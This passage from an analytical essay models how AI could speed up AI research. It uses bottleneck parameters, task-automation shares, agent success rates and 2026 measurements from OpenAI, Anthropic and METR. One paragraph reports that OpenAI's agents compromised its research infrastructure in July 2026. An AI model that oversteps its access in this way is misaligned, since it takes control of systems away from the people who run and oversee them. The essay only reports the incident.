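Some delays make an acceleration more abrupt. The next table again uses the steady five-year rise with s = 30 and compares immediate reallocation with no reallocation.

| Bottleneck and reallocation | Passes 2 after | Passes 10 after | Time from 2 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = −0.5, everyone moves | 0.2 years | 2.9 years | 2.7 years |
| ρ = −0.5, nobody moves | 1.0 years | 4.0 years | 3.0 years |
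| ρ = −2, everyone moves | 1.1 years | 3.7 years | 2.6 years |
| ρ = −2, nobody moves | 3.4 years | 4.9 years | 1.5 years |

If researchers can't switch tasks, the acceleration mainly comes later under Davidson's mild bottleneck. Under the strong bottleneck that the AI Futures Model uses for coding, the multiplier stays low for most of the five years and then rises much faster, from 10 to 30 in the last three weeks. This happens because the understaffed human tasks limit overall progress until AI takes them over.

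Actual reallocation would fall between these extremes, and it would get harder as f approached 100%. When f is 50% and rising by 16 percentage points a year, AI takes over about a third of the remaining human tasks within a year. At 90%, it takes over all of them in seven and a half months, so researchers who needed a year to retrain for those tasks would finish after AI had taken them over.

Deployment delays have a similar effect if they shrink over time. A constant one-year delay makes every date a year later and leaves the abruptness unchanged. But Davidson expects weaker AI to take longer to deploy than stronger AI. If the delay falls steadily from two years at f = 20% to six months at f = 100%, the rise in what AI can do still takes five years, but the rise in what it actually does takes 3.5. Under Amdahl's law, the multiplier then goes from 2 to 10 in 1.8 years instead of 2.6.

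Davidson expects shorter delays in adopting AI in AI research than in most of the economy, since the work doesn't involve customers and faces fewer regulations. He thinks delays elsewhere could make the public's experience much more abrupt than the growth in AI's abilities. AI's effect on the economy could stay small for years after AI became capable of a large one. The time between AI actually adding $10 trillion a year to world output and AI being able to kill everyone could then be much shorter than his model predicts, or AI could even gain that ability first.

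The time it takes to train a new model limits the acceleration. Ord calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the generation time, and he proves that progress can't become infinitely fast by a fixed date unless this time shrinks towards zero. A thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows why. If AI researchers double the speed of their own computers in two years, the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, computers are only 32 times as fast after four years, and their speed then multiplies by 16 each year.

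Ord thinks such a floor is likely, because even very fast researchers must wait for some steps. He expects progress to accelerate from its human pace to a much higher one, hold that rate for a while, and then slow near some limit on ability. The mid-2026 revision of the AI Futures Model includes one such wait, for the leading model's training run.

Long training runs also make a smooth curve rise in steps. If a company released a model every six months during the five-year example, each release would raise the automated share by 8 percentage points. Under the 1/(1−f) rule, the release that took the share from 52% to 60% would raise the multiplier from 2.1 to 2.5, while the release that took the share from 90% to 98% would raise the multiplier from 10 to 50.

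## What evidence there is for the parameters

A company could measure f and s by comparing who does each research task, and how much of it gets done, before and after AI. To estimate ρ, it would need to observe a change such as one kind of work becoming plentiful while the rest didn't. For λ, the change could be a team suddenly growing.

Jones proposes measuring a similar set of quantities: the share of research tasks that AI does, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. His list has no counterpart to λ, because in his model doubling a laboratory's budget at first doubles its rate of progress. In 2026, AI companies began publishing figures on the share and amount of AI work. Evidence on bottlenecks and crowding is older and less direct.

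### Success rates and the automated share

According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Their success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%, though neither rate measures the share of AI research that is automated.

Both count only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. If researchers delegate half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, agents complete only 23% of all tasks of that length. The mix of delegated tasks also changed between March and October, so some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning what to delegate.

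The weights given to different kinds of work are a further problem. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of coding tasks for inference software, which serves models to users. For research made up of only these two kinds of work, the time-weighted average success rate would be 68% if the checks used to take up four fifths of researchers' time, and 36% if they took up one fifth.

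A success rate for tasks of up to eight hours also leaves out longer projects and most decisions about what to work on. OpenAI's researchers still criticized the agents' judgement in interviews. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

A successful task may still take up a researcher's time. In the figures OpenAI published in September, which include successes with human help, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The figures exclude tasks with an uncertain outcome.

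Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* comes closest to measuring f. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Anthropic's AI model Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task. A separate Claude model then rated the tasks on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

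In August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. A forecaster could set f at zero, 26% or more than 90%, depending on how much human involvement they allow in work they count as automated. Under Kwa's 1/(1−f) rule, the input multiplier would be 1, 1.35 or more than 10.

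The share of AI-led work rose about three times as fast as f does in the five-year example. Some of this speed may come from the scale's categories, since a modest improvement in Claude could move many tasks from "collaborates" to "leads" at about the same time.

Anthropic weights tasks by human working time, which fits the definition of f only if that time is measured as it was before AI. Suppose coding used to take half of researchers' hours, and AI now does it while people spend a tenth of their time supervising. Coding is then only 10% of research by current hours, although f is 50%.

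Results from other tests differ widely on how much AI can do. Anthropic reported that Claude succeeded in 76% of coding sessions on the most open-ended problems in May 2026, as judged by another Claude. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen concludes that it cannot yet, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

### What spending and surveys imply

A company's accounts could give a lower bound for f. In Jones's model, if a laboratory divides its budget optimally, AI's share of spending can't exceed the share of tasks it does. The Rundown AI reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at list prices. If a researcher costs $4,000 a day, or about $1 million a year, AI makes up 37.5% of the combined cost, and f is at least that high. If a researcher costs $10,000 a day, the lower bound is 19%.

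These bounds are too high if running the AI costs OpenAI less than the list price, or if researchers use more AI than they would if they had to pay for it from their own budgets.

OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would trade for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40%. If 60 people with agents can do the work of 100 without them, the input multiplier is about 1.7. f would then be 40% under Kwa's rule, but only 16% under Davidson's upper bound.

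Such answers may be unreliable. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in February and found that the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size, the framing and the lack of detail in the questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

### How much work the agents do

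Companies publish more about how long their agents run than about how much the agents achieve. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, or about two agents running around the clock. More than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of an average day. The AI 2027 supplement's superhuman coder milestone requires 30 much faster agents per researcher.

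To turn running time into s, a forecaster also needs the automated share, f, and the value of an hour of an agent's work. Suppose f at OpenAI was 26%, the figure for AI-led work at Anthropic. Those tasks would then have taken 0.26 of each researcher's workday before AI. If an hour of an agent's work is worth an hour of a person's, s is 5.7/0.26, or about 22.

The value of Claude's time relative to a person's seems to vary. In one example from Anthropic, Claude took about two hours to find the cause of crashes in tens of thousands of training jobs, which would normally take a person two to three days. If a workday is eight hours, an hour of Claude's time was worth 8 to 12 hours of a person's.

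In the other, agents studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable result, in 800 hours of combined running time. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap in about a week. If the researchers worked 40 hours each, the agents closed about 0.4 times as much of the gap per hour as the researchers did, although the last part may have been harder to close. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

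The next table shows how the value of an agent's time affects the input multiplier at f = 26%, with Davidson's ρ of −0.5 and everyone moving to the remaining tasks.

| Value of an agent-hour, relative to a person's | AI speed (s) | Input multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 22 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 220 | 2.3 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.5 |

At this automated share, even a hundredfold error in s changes the multiplier by a factor of only about 1.5.

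Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The factors of 3 and 52 measure how much faster the finished program runs. They are easily mistaken for s, but they don't show how fast the AI worked or how much of the task it could do in a year.

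### Substitution between people and machines

Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, estimated how easily people and equipment can replace each other in research. They used US data from 1968 to 2019 and measured research output by patent applications. Their inputs were the number of researchers and a stock of research capital, which they calculated from past investment on the assumption that 15% of the stock wears out each year. They estimated the elasticity of substitution at 0.7 to 0.8, which corresponds to a ρ of −0.43 to −0.25.

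This is close to the −0.26 implied by Davidson's guesses for hardware research. With his weight of 0.3 on equipment, the range from Growiec and colleagues caps the gain from unlimited cognitive work at about 17 to 120, compared with his guess of 100.

The AI Futures Model assumes a milder bottleneck between coding labour and experiment compute, with a median of −0.155. If the true value were in the range from US patents and the weight on chips stayed at 0.66, unlimited coding labour would speed up experiments by a factor of only 2.6 to 5.3, compared with Lifland's figure of about 15. But the capital behind the patents includes telescopes, laboratory instruments and particle accelerators as well as computers, so that range may be a poor guide to chips.

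The elasticity between capital and labour is an even poorer guide to ρ between research tasks. Research capital and labour are totals across many tasks, and people use machines in most of the tasks they do themselves. Companies also respond to cheaper machines by automating more tasks. Jones and Tonetti show that the elasticity between capital and labour then no longer equals the elasticity between tasks. It may therefore overstate how well plentiful work on one task can substitute for scarce work on another.

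Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how well compute substitutes for researchers at AI companies, using data on research compute and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Two versions of their model gave opposite results. With compute measured by its raw amount, it was a good substitute for researchers, which implies a ρ above zero and no ceiling. When they allowed for the growing size of the leading models, compute and researchers were complements, which implies a ρ below zero.

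The versions disagree because an experiment on a leading model takes far more compute than it did a decade ago. Compute per researcher grew enormously as chips became cheaper relative to salaries, which looks as if companies were substituting compute for researchers. The number of large experiments a company could run per researcher grew much less. Which version is right depends on how well results from small models carry over to large ones. This is hard to tell from the historical data, which cover only four companies and about a decade.

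### Substitution between research tasks

Kwa points out that Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer also limits ρ. Suppose coding used to take half of researchers' time, AI speeds up nothing else, and researchers divide their time as productively as they can. The stronger the bottleneck, the more time they move from coding to other work, so coding must become much faster to produce eight times as much code.

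| ρ between coding and other work | How much faster coding must be | Time still spent on coding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 times | 50% |
| −0.5 | 14 times | 30% |
| −1 | 23 times | 17% |
| −2 | 75 times | 5% |

As ρ approaches negative infinity, an eightfold increase in code becomes impossible, because researchers would have no reason to write more than twice as much as before. A company that knows how its researchers spend their time could therefore estimate ρ from its own records.

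However, the estimate would depend on the quality of the code. If researchers still spend 17% of their time on coding, an eightfold increase in code implies a ρ of −1. If the useful increase was only fourfold, because some of the code is wordy or has little value, the same 17% implies a ρ of about −1.8. Neither number is a test of the AI Futures Model's value of −2, which applies between different coding tasks.

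Jones and Tonetti draw on economic history. They assume that tasks are complements and cite an estimate by Young (2025) that the elasticity between capital and labour is about 0.4 to 0.5. If the elasticity between tasks were the same, ρ would be between −1.5 and −1.

They then calculate how US business productivity would have grown if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, while machines and people kept improving at their actual rates. Almost all the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 disappears. Better machines helped mainly because businesses kept using them for more tasks. This result fits the weak-links view but doesn't test it independently, because the calculation assumes weak links exist.

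In Jones and Tonetti's projections, where AI automates both ordinary work and research, output is only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would be without the acceleration. The acceleration is similarly slow over the next 75 years whether AI eventually automates every task or people always do a few of them.

The model's result depends on the pace of automation as well as on weak links. The model bases that pace on history, which Jones and Tonetti estimated by asking ChatGPT what share of tasks machines did at different times. They call this estimate the weak point of their results and expect the numbers to change. If the automated share, f, rises much faster in AI research than it did historically, the same bottlenecks allow a much larger speedup.

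### Crowding and the limit from compute

Between 1968 and 2019, patent applications grew by 3.2% a year, research capital by 3.4% and the number of researchers by 2.1%. If nothing else had changed, λ would be around 1, which would mean little crowding. But Growiec and colleagues also find that researchers' productivity rose by about 1% a year, and they acknowledge that companies may have become more inclined to patent their inventions. Slow trends like these can't show what would happen if AI suddenly multiplied the number of researchers.

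Forecasters often estimate a single exponent that combines the effects of crowding and the shortage of compute. Redwood Research estimates that researchers working about 5 times as fast would double the overall pace of AI progress. By its reading, the AI Futures Project's model requires them to work about 8 times as fast for the same doubling, and Anthropic's statements imply about 40 times.

If software accounts for two thirds of AI progress, as Redwood Research assumes, doubling the overall pace requires software to improve 2.5 times as fast. The three estimates then correspond to exponents of about 0.55, 0.44 and 0.25. A tenfold increase in research labour makes software improve about 3.5 times as fast at the highest exponent and about 1.8 times as fast at the lowest.

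A sudden loss of chips could provide better evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training, and the compute going to reinforcement learning fell sharply. In August, new restrictions on its Astra models cut their share of the chips further, but researchers moved most of the freed chips to other models. OpenAI published how its use of chips changed, but a forecaster would also need to know how much its research slowed down.

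Several parameters rest on judgement alone. They include Davidson's ρ between cognitive tasks, the AI Futures Model's ρ between coding tasks, and the separate effects of faster researchers and more researchers in the AI 2027 supplement. So does the assumption that people who move to new tasks are as productive as those already doing them. GATE's λ at least starts from the Stockfish data.

### A check against measured acceleration

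Forecasters can also test the parameters together by comparing the rate of AI progress that the parameters predict with the actual rate. The best data come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal benchmark results, training compute, staffing data and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

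METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check these conclusions.

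If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone makes overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. Under Redwood Research's assumptions about software and labour, this requires an input multiplier of about 3.8. Replacing 1.9 with METR's lower estimate of 1.4 reduces the required input multiplier to about 2.0.

The lower estimate fits the multiplier of 2.1 calculated earlier for f = 26% and s = 22. The central estimate is too high for that share, at which even unlimited AI gives only 2.5. The comparison may also understate the multiplier, because the earlier period that METR used already included some help from AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives that period as March 2024 to October 2025.

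The mismatch may arise because AI also speeds up tasks that people still lead. At Anthropic, AI collaborated on most of the work it didn't lead, and setting f to 26% leaves out any speedup from that help.
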